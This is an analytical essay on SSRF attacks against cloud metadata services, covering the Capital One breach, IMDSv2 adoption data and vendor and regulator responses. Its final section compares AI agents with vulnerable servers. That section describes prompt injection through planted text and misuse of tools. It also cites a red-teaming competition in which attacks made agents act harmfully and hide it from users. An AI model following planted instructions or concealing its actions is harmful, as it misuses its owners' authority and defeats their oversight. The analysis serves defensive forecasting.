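On January 31, 2024, Ivanti disclosed an SSRF flaw that attackers were already exploiting in its gateways, which employees use to connect to a company's network from outside. The flaw let outsiders reach restricted functions without logging in, and attackers combined it with another flaw to run commands on the gateway. As with Exchange, attackers used a forged request to get past authentication and then did the damage by other means. A gateway is also a particularly good pivot because it exists to connect people to internal systems.

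The March 2025 episode is the weakest of the five as evidence of harm. *Campaign Targets Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata via SSRF* (2025), by the network security company F5, reports requests that tried to make websites fetch credentials from Amazon's old metadata service. A worldwide set of sensors recorded the requests. Scouting began on March 13 and the main activity on March 15, and the requests had stopped by March 25. They came from several addresses, but F5 concluded that a single actor was behind them because each address varied its requests in the same random way.

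F5 calls the campaign novel. Nobody had reported it before, but it used the same method as the Capital One breach six years earlier. F5 names no victim and no stolen data. Under the test borrowed from CISA, attempts on decoys count as malicious use, so the campaign belongs in the record as an attempt. It shows that somebody in 2025 still thought it worthwhile to look for machines with ungated metadata, though a scan of this kind costs very little to run.

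### From the first warning to the first theft

Krebs on Security concluded within days of Thompson's arrest that her methods had been "well understood for years". The number of years depends on which warning one counts as the first.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the thefts of March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest SSRF reference in MITRE's entry | 2008 | About 11 years |
| Amazon introduces roles for its machines | 2012 | About 7 years |
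| Conference talk by Andrés Riancho | August 2014 | 4 years 7 months |
| Published report of the flaw at ESEA | April 2016 | 2 years 11 months |
| Essay by Colin Percival | October 2016 | 2 years 5 months |

Riancho, a security researcher, showed at the Black Hat conference how an intruder could get from a flaw in a web application to credentials in Amazon's cloud. The ESEA report describes how a researcher found SSRF at an online gaming league and used it to query the metadata service. Percival, a software developer, wrote that handing out credentials through the metadata service was the most dangerous feature of Amazon's cloud machines, because any program that could be made to send a web request could fetch them.

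Under the rule adopted earlier, the lag starts once there is a public description and vulnerable systems are in use. Roles existed from 2012. Riancho's talk means that a public description existed by August 2014, and there may be earlier, unindexed ones. The lag is therefore between four and a half and seven years, most likely towards the lower end. The two dates from 2016 are poor starting points because they repeat a warning that was already public, though they would suit someone who thinks the lag should start only when the warning reaches ordinary developers rather than a conference audience.

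Even four and a half years is probably an overestimate, because the end date, March 2019, marks only the earliest theft that anyone can prove. Thompson's scan found at least 200 organisations whose credentials could be stolen, and they had presumably been exposed for some time. If a more discreet attacker had run the same scan in 2017, it would probably have left only a few odd lines in logs that the companies were not checking. The figure is therefore best read as no more than about four and a half to seven years.

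Individual flaws follow a very different timetable. Attacks on Exchange began on January 3, 2021, and Microsoft published its notice on March 2, so the lag is minus 58 days. The lag for Ivanti is also negative. For Adminer it is about four months, which is also an upper limit because Mandiant first saw the flaw in use in June 2021, and attacks may have begun earlier.

Three flaws are too few for a meaningful average, and the sample is biased because flaws that attackers find before the vendor does make the news, while an SSRF bug that nobody exploits gets only a catalogue number. Still, attackers took years to exploit SSRF as a class and months or less to exploit an individual flaw, a difference large enough to remain even if the bias is considerable. Part of the explanation must be that early attackers had to learn that the technique was useful. By 2021 they knew, and demonstration code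 for Adminer was available in the same month as the warning.

### Thefts that nobody announced

Thompson's case allows a rough estimate of how many breaches are missing from the record, which is unusual because missing cases are rarely counted. At least 30 organisations lost data to her, and prosecutors named one, or about 3 percent. That one is at most half a percent of the 200 or more that lost credentials. Some of the others may have told their customers or a regulator without attracting attention, so the true rate of disclosure is probably higher. But without the trial, the public would have no reason to think that the state agency or the university had lost data.

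Reported counts fairly clearly understate thefts through SSRF, so a year with no reported thefts is weak evidence that there were none. Multiplying every later count by thirty would still be a mistake, because that figure comes from one careless thief and the law on notifying people about stolen data varies by place and by type of data.

Some cases are also missing because they were described in other terms. Prosecutors described the Capital One theft as a firewall misconfiguration. The bank called it a configuration vulnerability and said it was not specific to the cloud. Krebs on Security and the experts it interviewed called it SSRF. Someone searching company announcements for "SSRF" would miss this case, the best documented one, and could not tell how many other "misconfigurations" were forged requests.

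### Demonstrations, spikes and catalogue entries

Other errors push the count up. *AWS Customer Security Incidents*, a public list on GitHub, includes the ESEA report, similar findings at Dropbox and the charting company Plotly, and Mandiant's account of UNC2903. Only Mandiant's account describes a theft, and the others are researchers' demonstrations. If the ESEA report counted as the first attack, the lag after Riancho's talk would shrink from four years and seven months to 20 months.

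Security companies' reports of rising attacks are hard to interpret without the underlying counts. A rise of 400 percent can mean an increase from two attempts to ten, or from two thousand to ten thousand, and a word like "spike" is no clearer. F5, for example, calls the campaign of March 2025 a brief spike without giving the number of requests, though the same report counts over 69,000 attempts that month against one old flaw in a software-testing tool. Request counts are a poor measure anyway, because one person with a script can send as many requests as they like. Counting addresses would have made F5's single actor look like many attackers.

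CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws avoids these problems because each entry requires evidence of exploitation, but counting its SSRF entries by year would still be misleading. The catalogue began in November 2021, and its dates show when CISA added each flaw, which can be long after the attacks. CISA added the Adminer flaw in September 2025, so the count would place UNC2903's 2021 theft in 2025. The catalogue also includes only flaws with a CVE number. This excludes the campaign F5 saw, which F5 notes was unrelated to any such flaw, and the Capital One breach, because the weakness in the bank's firewall had no CVE number either.

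## Measuring how fast token-gated metadata services spread

The benefit of IMDSv2 depends on how many machines still accept metadata requests without a token, as the one UNC2903 stole from did. Amazon is the provider to study because its customers had to turn the protection on themselves, one machine at a time. Azure and Google Cloud enforce comparable protections by default, as Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) notes, so neither has an adoption curve worth measuring.

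### Four annual surveys

The most useful public data series comes from Datadog, which has reported the share of its customers' Amazon machines that enforce IMDSv2 and so refuse metadata requests without a token.

| Date of data | Sample | Machines enforcing IMDSv2 | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Over 600 organisations | 7% | 2 years 10 months |
| About October 2023 | Thousands of organisations | 21% | Almost 4 years |
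| September 2024 | Thousands of organisations | 32% | 4 years 10 months |
| By October 2025 | Thousands of organisations | About half | Almost 6 years |

The 2023 figure comes from Datadog (2023), the company's announcement of that year's report. The 2025 figure is less exact than the others because *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives it as "one in two", which could mean anything from about 45 to 55 percent. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) gives no figure for IMDSv2, so the latest point in the series is more than a year old.

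Datadog also widened its sample. In 2022 it looked only at customers of its cloud security product. By 2024 it had added customers of its general monitoring or log storage products, who probably pay less attention to security settings. If so, the wider sample lowered the later figures, and adoption among any fixed group of companies grew somewhat faster than the table shows.

A second bias affects all four years. Every company in the series pays Datadog to monitor its systems, and such companies are probably more careful than AWS customers as a whole. Datadog acknowledged the bias in 2022 but argued that its customers vary enough in size, industry and location to represent AWS users worldwide. That variety does little to correct the bias, because a small retailer and a large bank can both be more careful than their competitors.

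*Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (Verdet et al., 2023) provides one outside check on the start of the series. It examined files written for Terraform, a tool that automatically creates cloud machines from developers' descriptions of them. The old metadata service was on in 915 of 963 cases and off in the other 5 percent. A file may create hundreds of machines or none, so the two measures are not equivalent, but 5 percent is close enough to Datadog's 7 percent to suggest that adoption started low.

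### Supporting the new version and refusing the old one

Almost any machine on Amazon's cloud could use IMDSv2 from the day it came out, so a measure of support would have been near 100 percent from the start. AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* separates support from enforcement, and its first step is for customers to find the machines that allow either version. Datadog now checks customers' machines with the rule *EC2 instances should enforce IMDSv2*, which passes a machine only if its settings require the token and the change has taken effect. The annual figures probably use much the same test.

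In 2024 Datadog found that 70 percent of machines had used only the new version during the previous two weeks, although just 32 percent enforced it. A machine that enforces the new version cannot use the old one, so the 70 percent includes the 32 percent that were already protected. Customers could apparently have enforced the new version on another 38 percent of machines without breaking anything. The remaining 30 percent ran at least one program that still relied on the old version.

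Datadog says the customers running those 380 machines could have enforced the new version with "no functional impact", which seems a little too confident. A two-week window can miss a job that runs once a month. Datadog's evidence also came from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of the commands that customers' software sends to its cloud, where each entry can record which version of the metadata service supplied the credentials. A program that asks the old service only for the machine's name would probably not appear in that log, but it would still fail once the old service was off. Even if a quarter of the 380 machines were unsafe to change, that would leave 285 exposed only because nobody had changed a setting.

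Datadog Security Labs' guide *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) explains that a customer might hesitate because it first has to find the programs that still use the old version. Amazon's tools for this each have limits. One identifies the machine but, when many applications share it, not which application made the request. Another identifies the role whose credentials came from the old version, but not always the machine. A third identifies the exact program but takes considerable effort to install across a large company.

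The company then has to work out who owns each program. If nobody labelled it, someone may have to trace it back to its source code and look up who last edited it. The owners must update their code, or replace an outdated library that makes the old kind of request, and release the result. The company can safely refuse old requests only after the owners have done this. The people who configure machines are also often in a different team from the people responsible for security. Slack and the Indian payments company CRED have both published accounts of this process, which Datadog Security Labs cites as evidence that it is a lot of work for a large organisation.

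Most of this effort goes into finding out whether the change is safe. It was probably safe on the 380 machines, but their owners had no reason to know that until they checked.

### What the 2024 survey measured

Datadog reported that 32 percent of machines had adopted IMDSv2 by September 2024, but that the average per organisation was 47 percent. For the second figure, it calculated the share for each organisation and then averaged the shares, so a company with ten machines counted as much as one with ten thousand. It chose this method to keep its largest customers from dominating the trend.

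An example with two invented companies reproduces both numbers. The larger company enforces the new version on 176 of its 800 machines, or 22 percent, and the smaller on 144 of its 200, or 72 percent. Together they enforce it on 320 of 1,000 machines, or 32 percent, but the average of their two rates is 47 percent. The results differ because the larger company protects a smaller share of its machines, and the same must have been true, on average, of Datadog's larger customers. The gap was smaller a year earlier, when the average per organisation was 25 percent and the share of machines was 21 percent. Smaller customers seem to have increased enforcement much faster than large ones in between, unless the mix of customers changed.

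Enforcement also varied widely between organisations, so the average describes few of them. In 2024, 22 percent enforced the new version on none of their machines, 23 percent enforced it on all of them, and another 10 percent enforced it on more than four-fifths but not all. Given the average of 47 percent, the remaining 45 percent of organisations must have enforced it on about a third of their machines on average.

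An attacker targeting a particular company needs only one exposed machine. On that measure the situation was worse than either headline figure suggests, because 77 percent of organisations had at least one machine that accepted ungated requests, compared with 95 percent in 2022. The Capital One breach began at one firewall, and protecting 80 percent of its other machines would have done little to help a bank in that position.

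Newer machines were also more likely to enforce the new version. Forty-two percent of those launched in the two weeks before the survey did, compared with only 10 percent of those more than a year old. A machine usually keeps the setting chosen at launch until somebody changes it, and AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2* still warns customers that machines launched before mid-2024 may allow the old version.

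Most of the unprotected machines were probably less than a year old. If every machine under a year old enforced the new version at the newest machines' rate of 42 percent, older machines would have to make up about 31 percent of the sample to bring the overall rate down to 32 percent. Out of every 1,000 machines, 312 would then be older, 31 of them protected, and 688 would be younger, 289 of them protected. That leaves 680 unprotected machines, about 400 of them less than a year old. The younger machines probably did worse on average than the newest ones, since the rate was rising. In that case, older machines made up less of the sample, and recent machines made up even more of the unprotected total.

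Almost five years after the defence came out, customers were still launching most new machines without it. If the rate for new machines had stayed at 42 percent, the overall share would have levelled off near there once customers had replaced all their old machines. A year later, the overall share was about half, so customers must have either enforced the new version on a larger share of new machines or added it to running ones.

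### Fitting a curve

New practices often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. The usual formula for this pattern is the logistic curve, S(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(t − t<sub>0</sub>)</sup>), where S is the share that has adopted by time t, t<sub>0</sub> is the midpoint, when the share passes one half, and k is the speed.

On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise by k every year, so the curve can be fitted by converting each share to log-odds and drawing the best straight line through the points. The odds are the share that has adopted divided by the share that has not, so 7 percent gives 7/93, or 0.075. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Below, time is measured in years from September 2022, and the 2025 share is 50 percent.

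| Time | Measured share | Odds | Log-odds | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.075 | −2.59 | 8% |
| 1 | 21% | 0.266 | −1.32 | 17% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.471 | −0.75 | 32% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.000 | 0.00 | 52% |

The mean of the four times is 1.5 and the mean of the log-odds is −1.17. The slope of the best line comes from multiplying each point's distance from the mean time by its log-odds, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the squared distances:

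k = (1.5 × 2.59 + 0.5 × 1.32 − 0.5 × 0.75 + 1.5 × 0) / 5 = 0.83

The odds that a machine enforces the new version therefore grew by a factor of about 2.3 each year. The line crosses zero, where the share is one half, at 1.5 + 1.17/0.83 = 2.9 years, or August 2025. The adoption lag from the November 2019 release to half enforcement is about five years and nine months.

Extending the line forward gives about 71 percent for September 2026 and 90 percent for March 2028, more than eight years after release. Extending it backward gives about 3 percent for June 2021, when UNC2903 was active, and 42 percent for March 2025, when F5 recorded its scan. More than half of all machines probably still had what the scan targeted.

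The adoption lag for IMDSv2 depends on the unit counted. The average share of machines per organisation that enforce it rose from 25 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2024, and a line through those two points reaches 50 percent around the end of October 2024, about five years after release. The share of organisations that enforce it on every machine rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 23 percent in 2024, and a line through those points reaches 50 percent in February 2026, six years and three months after release. Two points are a thin basis for a line, but the gap of more than a year between these dates comes entirely from what Datadog chose to count, so a forecast based on the adoption lag for IMDSv2 should specify which measure it uses.

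### How much the curve can bear

The vagueness of the 2025 figure turns out to matter little.

| Share assumed for 2025 | k | One half | Share in September 2026 | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.77 | October 2025 | 67% | August 2028 |
| 50% | 0.83 | August 2025 | 71% | March 2028 |
| 55% | 0.89 | June 2025 | 75% | December 2027 |

Having only four points matters much more. On a logistic curve the log-odds would rise by the same amount each year, but they rose by 1.26, then 0.57, then 0.75. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for k, which accounts for this scatter, runs from about 0.4 to 1.3. Tilting the fitted line around its centre to those two slopes gives 90 percent dates of September 2032 for the lower slope and November 2026 for the higher. The interval also assumes that each year's error is independent of the next, which is probably untrue because the same vendor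 surveyed an overlapping set of customers.

The logistic curve may also not be the right kind of curve. It suits something that spreads by imitation, where each adopter makes the next one more likely. Some of that happened here as word of the Capital One breach got around. But Amazon also changed some of its defaults from late 2022 onwards, which protects new machines even if their owners have never heard of IMDSv2. Growth from default changes comes in jumps, then slows as the remaining old machines become harder to reach.

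A curve fitted to the first three points in late 2024 would have forecast 57 percent for the following autumn. The actual figure in the 2025 survey was about 50 percent. One miss of seven points does not discredit the curve, but an overestimate is what one would expect if growth was meeting more resistance than the formula allows.

The formula assumes that the share eventually approaches 100 percent, so it can't represent adoption that stalls below that level. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with a ceiling L, and the odds with S/(L − S), makes the curve level off at L instead.

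| Ceiling | Forecast for autumn 2025 from the first three points | Share in September 2026 | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 71% | March 2028 |
| 80% | 53% | 65% | Never |
| 70% | 51% | 61% | Never |

The lower ceilings would have forecast 2025 better. They also fit all four points about as well as the original, missing them by an average of 1.5 or 1.6 percentage points instead of 1.8. These differences are far too small to determine the ceiling, and if the true figure for 2025 was 55 percent, the 80 percent and 100 percent ceilings did equally well. All three curves cross one half in August or September 2025, so the adoption lag to half enforcement barely depends on the ceiling. The 90 percent date does depend on it and deserves very little weight.

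Enforcement rose by about 18 percentage points in the year after Datadog's 2024 report, the largest rise in the series. In that report, Houston Hopkins, a cloud security specialist who organises the conference fwd:cloudsec, had predicted that enforcement would "soon reach a plateau". He thought companies would turn to data perimeters, which are rules that make stolen credentials useless outside a company's own network or accounts, and would then have less need to complete enforcement. Companies did adopt data perimeters, and more than half of organisations had them according to Datadog's 2026 report. Hopkins gave no date or level for the plateau, and nothing published since rules out one at 70 or 80 percent.

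Experience with a similar defence suggests that IMDSv2 adoption is likely to plateau. Amazon offers a setting that stops customers from accidentally making their storage folders public, and since April 2023 it has applied that setting to new folders automatically. According to Datadog's 2024 report, the share of folders covered rose from 73 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2024. In 2025 Tafani-Dereeper described adoption as plateauing. Some folders are public on purpose, to serve website files, and there is no similar reason to leave the old metadata service on. But the storage setting was much easier to adopt than IMDSv2 and was on by default for new folders, and its adoption still stalled with many older folders uncovered.

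If adoption never rose above 80 percent, one machine in five would continue to answer forged requests for as long as Amazon kept the old version of the metadata service running.

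## Judging what vendors and regulators did

Customers can disable the old metadata service for one machine or one account at a time, but only Amazon can disable it for everyone, and it has not done so. A forecaster can use the dates of decisions by Amazon since 2019, and by its two main competitors, to estimate roughly how long a provider takes to go from offering a defence to applying it.

### Ten steps in seven years

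The launch date below comes from AWS's *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019). Most of the others come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), which includes a timeline, and AWS's *Document history*, the change log of its user guide. (The mid-2024 step was a plan when Amazon published the timeline, but its later guidance treats that date as the dividing line.)

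| Date | Amazon's step | Protection for a customer who did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2019 | Releases IMDSv2 | None |
| February 2020 | Starts checking that new products in its software marketplace support IMDSv2 | None |
| October 3, 2022 | Lets the maker of a machine image, the template for new machines, require the token | None |
| March 2023 | Ships its operating system Amazon Linux 2023 with the token required | On machines running that system |
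| November 2023 | Requires the token for "quick start" launches from its website | On machines launched that way |
| March 25, 2024 | Lets customers make the token the default for an account | None |
| Mid-2024 | Requires the token on newly released types of machine | On those types |
| December 1, 2024 | Lets a company set that default across all its accounts at once | None |
| February 24, 2026 | Lets customers block the launch of machines that accept the old version | None |
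| October 22, 2026 | Adds a metric that shows which machines still allow the old version | None |

Amazon released the defence less than four months after Capital One disclosed its breach. That is quick for a change that also needed new versions of Amazon's software development kits, so some of the work may have started earlier. Amazon did not mention the bank in its announcement, and the main evidence that the breach prompted the release is its timing.

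Progress then slowed. The marketplace checks covered support but not enforcement, and AWS (2022) announced the setting on machine images 32 months later. The first step that protected anyone automatically came more than three years after the release.

Each of the three automatic protections also covers only one way of starting a machine. None of them applies if a company's engineers use a script they wrote in 2021 to launch an older type of machine from the company's own image. The security blogger christophetd explained in 2024 that Amazon checks the individual machine's settings, then the account's default, then the image, and allows the old version if none of these is set. This apparently still holds, because AWS warns customers who turn on the 2026 enforcement that launches will fail unless one of those three settings requires the token. By the milestones set out earlier, Amazon has released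 the defence but has not fully reached a secure default after seven years.

This may also explain part of the gap between small and large customers in Datadog's surveys. Enforcement rose much faster among small companies in the year after November 2023, when the default changed on Amazon's website, and small companies probably start more of their machines by hand there.

According to AWS (2024), the account-wide setting applied separately to each region, a geographic group of data centres, and did not change existing machines. A company with 20 accounts in five regions had to set it 100 times, until the December 2024 change allowed a single policy for all of them. Even the 2026 enforcement, the strictest control in the table, does not affect running machines that already accept the old version.

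A wider default might have caused few problems, at least for new systems. Fedora Project's *Register EC2 Cloud Images with IMDSv2-only AMI flag* proposed requiring the token on images of Fedora, a version of Linux. It reports that Amazon Linux 2023 had already required the token during its preview without drawing complaints, and that only some internal tests needed changes. But people who try a preview are not typical customers, and a company with ten-year-old programs would probably have had more to fix.

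### How Google retired its old endpoints

Google and Microsoft chose a simpler protection. Their metadata services require a fixed header, an extra line showing that the request is intended for the service. An attacker who can control only the request's address through an SSRF flaw can't add this line. Google introduced the requirement with version 1 of its service, "for security reasons". Two US senators later said that Google's protection had been mandatory since 2013 and Microsoft's since 2017, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*.

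Google kept two older versions of its metadata service running beside the new one, and the header was not mandatory on them, according to GitGuardian's *Legacy metadata endpoints should not be explicitly enabled*. Google deprecated the older versions on September 30, 2019 and shut them down on September 30, 2020, according to Google Cloud's *v0.1 and v1beta1 metadata server endpoints deprecation*. Google customers who had not disabled them were therefore still exposed in March 2019, when Thompson was scanning Amazon's customers.

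Google thus took about six years to announce the end of ungated access and another year to carry it out. On the same schedule, Amazon would be switching off IMDSv1 about now, but it has published no date for doing so. The comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, whose metadata service was over ten years old when IMDSv2 came out. Google added its header when its cloud was young and the change could break fewer customers' programs.

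When Amazon launched IMDSv2, it argued that a session token was always strictly more effective than a fixed header, because many real SSRF flaws let the attacker add headers too. That seems correct for any one machine, but protection across all machines also depends on how many enforce the defense, and for years most did not enforce the token. In September 2022, 7 percent of machines in Datadog's sample did. Even if the token stopped every attack, a header required on all machines would have protected more of them by stopping just one flaw in 14, assuming that flaws were spread evenly. As more machines enforced the token, that threshold rose to about one in three by September 2024 and one in two by late 2025.

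### The Wyden letters

Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, on August 5, 2019, one week after Capital One announced the breach. GeekWire reports that he asked whether Thompson had used SSRF, how many customers had been compromised by such attacks in the past two years, and what Amazon had done to warn them. His main argument, quoted in Finextra's *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach* (2019), was that one company's configuration error is a matter for that company, but if several make similar errors, it is time to ask whether the technology should be safer and whether its maker shares the blame.

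Stephen Schmidt, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, replied on August 13. According to CRN, he wrote that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He said the attacker got in through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured, and that the bank's permissions, which were probably broader than it intended, made matters worse. He said he knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF compromises among Amazon's customers, though Banking Dive reports he conceded that there might be small numbers that nobody had reported to Amazon.

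Schmidt also promised that Amazon would scan for customers' misconfigured firewalls, try harder to help customers set narrow permissions, and push wider use of its tools for spotting unusual activity (O'Gara, 2019). All three promises aimed to help customers avoid or notice mistakes, and none changed a default.

In October Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, quotes their claim that Amazon was selling "defective" services and may have committed an unfair business practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. They argued that Amazon had probably known of the danger since a public demonstration in 2014, presumably Riancho's talk, and had certainly known since mid-2018, when someone outside the company reported it. Amazon's spokesperson called the letter "baseless" and said that the attacker could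 have used other methods instead of SSRF, given the access she already had. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but has brought no public case against Amazon over the breach.

Amazon's claim that SSRF was a later, replaceable step is the weakest part of its defence. Amazon treats the misconfigured firewall and the forged request as two events, but the firewall's error was relaying outsiders' requests to places they could not otherwise reach. Amazon's launch announcement for IMDSv2, published about a month after the senators' second letter, weakens the claim further. It lists misconfigured firewalls first among the four problems the new version guards against, and says that the vast majority of the firewall products Amazon analysed would not pass on the request that opens a session. So Amazon could block most attacks of this type without any customer repairing a firewall.

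The claim that there were no other noteworthy cases also looks doubtful in hindsight. Prosecutors had mentioned more than 30 other victims at about the time Schmidt wrote, and the court record later confirmed thefts on that scale. Schmidt said Amazon had contacted those companies and that they had not reported significant problems. The christophetd post also quotes Scott Piper, a specialist in Amazon's cloud, as saying in September 2018 that abuse of the metadata service was "becoming a weekly occurrence". He made the comment in passing on social media and may have been counting researchers' findings along with thefts. Still, a provider sees only the cases that customers notice and report, and the same will apply to companies that sell agents.

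Amazon's point about permissions is much better. Only Capital One could know which files its firewall needed, and no metadata service can check that.

### A penalty for the customer

Regulators publicly penalized only Capital One. On August 6, 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, fined the bank $80 million and issued a cease-and-desist order. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) calls it the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach. The Federal Reserve issued its own order, without a fine, requiring the bank's board to submit a written plan for better risk management.

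According to Cybersecurity Dive, the OCC faulted Capital One for failing to set up effective risk assessment before it moved significant operations to the public cloud, and for not correcting the deficiencies promptly. It gave the bank some credit for how it notified customers and repaired the damage. Capital One had to form a compliance committee and report every quarter. The OCC ended the order on August 31, 2022, after deciding the bank no longer needed the extra oversight.

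These grounds concern the bank's own management, which fits Amazon's side of the argument. But the OCC was judging whether a bank had managed its risks, and a bank that rents a product with a known weakness is responsible for managing that weakness, whoever created it. The order therefore does not settle whether Amazon should have sold the product with that weakness. Some members of Congress wanted closer supervision of the providers. The Office of Rep. Velázquez (2019) published a letter asking the Treasury secretary to have regulators consider designating the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as systemically important, which would have put them under more scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

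Customers also sued, and in December 2021 the bank agreed to pay $190 million to settle their class action. Both the bank and Amazon denied all liability. The settlement and the fine together come to about $2.50 for each person affected.

The two accounts of responsibility conflict less than the letters suggest, because they explain different facts. Customers' mistakes explain which of Amazon's customers lost data and how much. Most customers did not have a firewall that relayed strangers' requests, and a victim whose role had narrow permissions had less to lose. These mistakes do not explain why one person with a single technique could collect credentials from 200 organisations, because those organisations had little in common except their cloud provider and are unlikely to have been unusually careless in the same way by chance. The unsafe default explains that much better, and it also explains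 why the same mistake would have been less dangerous on a cloud that required the header.

The provider's choices therefore seem more useful than customers' competence, which probably changes slowly, for predicting how many organisations will suffer a breach. An organisation's permissions matter more for predicting its own losses. An investigator who looks at one victim at a time, as the OCC did, will nearly always find a customer's mistake.

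The penalty also doesn't seem to have made other customers act faster. Datadog collected its first data two years after the fine, within weeks of the order's end, and found very low enforcement. Banks may have responded more than other customers, but the figures don't separate the two groups.

### Testing the effect of defaults

Datadog attributes the growth of IMDSv2 partly to Amazon's changes to its defaults and partly to wider awareness. In the same 2024 report, Houston Hopkins, who predicted the plateau in enforcement, named more secure defaults as the change with the most impact. The survey figures alone can't show whether he was right, because awareness grew over the same years.

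A second case is Amazon's protection against accidentally public storage folders, which has been on by default for new folders since April 2023. Coverage rose from 73 to 79 percent between Datadog's 2023 and 2024 surveys, and Datadog thought awareness and the new default were the likely causes.

Datadog published the 2023 figure that November, about seven months after the default changed. Both measurements therefore probably come from after the change, so they don't provide a before-and-after comparison. Some of the change's effect may already be in the 73 percent.

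The rise could be due entirely to the default, entirely to owners switching the protection on, or to a mixture of the two. If 73 of 100 folders have the protection and customers create 29 more, all protected by default, while leaving the old ones alone, then 102 of 129 folders have it, or 79 percent. If the number of folders stays the same, owners must have switched the setting on for six of the 27 unprotected ones, which is more than a fifth of them in a year. The published figures fit either explanation because they leave out how many folders customers created and deleted.

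Coverage also doesn't measure safety. Over the same year, the share of Amazon storage folders that were actually public barely changed, from 1.5 percent to 1.48 percent. Most folders that gained the protection would probably never have become public anyway, and because the default applied to new folders, those that customers had already made public kept their settings. The default may well have prevented accidents, but showing that would require an estimate of how many would have happened without it.

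Microsoft's figures look better. The share of its comparable storage containers that were public fell from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, and since November 2023 Microsoft has blocked public access by default on new storage accounts. For new private containers alone to cause that drop, the total number of containers would have had to grow by about 92 percent within a year, which seems like a lot. Some owners probably closed or deleted public containers, or the companies in Datadog's sample changed, so the default probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

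Comparing machines by age has a similar weakness. Newly launched machines enforced IMDSv2 about four times as often as machines more than a year old. Effective defaults would produce this gap, but so would careful companies replacing their machines often while careless ones leave theirs running for years.

A better test would compare machines that the same customers launched in the same month, some on types that Amazon released after mid-2024 and some on older types. Awareness and carefulness would affect both groups about equally, but only the newer types would have the protective default. Customers might still be a little more careful with machines of the newer types, but this bias would be far smaller than in a comparison across years. Datadog's published surveys do not divide machines this way, though its data would probably allow it.

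Until someone runs that test, the strongest evidence for defaults is the contrast between providers. Google and Microsoft made a protection compulsory, so their customers have it. Amazon made a stronger one the default on some routes, but in September 2024, with all three of its automatic protections in place, 58 percent of newly launched machines still lacked it. Three companies are a tiny sample, but differences between their customers are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The contrast suggests that forecasters of agent compromises should consider whether the makers of tool servers will turn a protection on for everyone or only offer it.

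## Checking whether agents are a fair comparison

The record of SSRF breaches gives a good starting estimate of infrastructure compromise through agents only if the conditions that produced it also apply to agents. Nine conditions matter most to the forecast.

| Feature of the SSRF record | Do agents share it? | Push on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable program sits in a trusted position | Yes, if they can reach internal systems | None |
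| Outsiders can borrow its authority | Yes, and often more of it | Larger losses per breach |
| A cheap fix exists outside the faulty program | Only for some agents | Slower defence |
| Owners don't see the exposure | Yes | None |
| Developers can repair the flaw in code | Not for prompt injection | Attacks go on for longer |
| Attackers usually control only part of a request | Often not | Token gating helps less |
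| Each customer has to switch the defence on | Not for hosted agents | Faster defence |
| Attackers rely on their own skill and simple scripts | Less and less | Earlier attacks |
| Old machines stay in service for years | Less so | Faster defence |

### What carries over

An agent with internal access closely resembles a vulnerable server. It sits where outsiders cannot, and whoever controls its input can use its authority. (A chatbot with no tools has no authority to borrow, so the comparison does not apply to it.)

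Agents often hold more kinds of authority than a server does. A cloud machine has one role, but a tool server that drives a browser may run with access to the user's browser profile. Syed notes that the reported impact of SSRF in one such server therefore includes the user's logged-in sessions. He also describes systems in which one agent delegates a task to another, which then acts with the trust placed in the first. He gives no real case of an attack through delegation, but an owner who checked each agent separately could easily miss what they can do together.

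IMDSv2 protected applications that nobody had repaired, with almost no disruption to legitimate software. Agents have a partial equivalent. Syed recommends restricting a tool server's outgoing connections in the operating system, regardless of the tool's own checks. A tool server that looks up stock levels needs to reach only one database, so its owner can block all other outgoing connections without losing anything. A company can also stop a web-reading tool from reaching internal addresses, which would prevent ordinary SSRF through that tool.

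That would not have protected the insurance company, though, because its agent needed the file-search tool it used to open the claims report. The adoption figures for IMDSv2 are so probably too optimistic as a forecast for the defences that matter most against planted text.

Agents' owners are no more likely to notice the danger than Amazon's customers were. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks had to make an agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer that the user reads. A user could check the agent's record of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect in practice. Capital One's logs also contained evidence of its breach for four months before the company learned of it.

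### How often planted text works

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the competition with several AI developers and two government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In the 41 scenarios, agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 percent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

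Unlike real attackers, the participants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. I would not rely too heavily on that bound, because a few skilled participants seem to have had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a skilled attacker's own success rate would be higher than the average.

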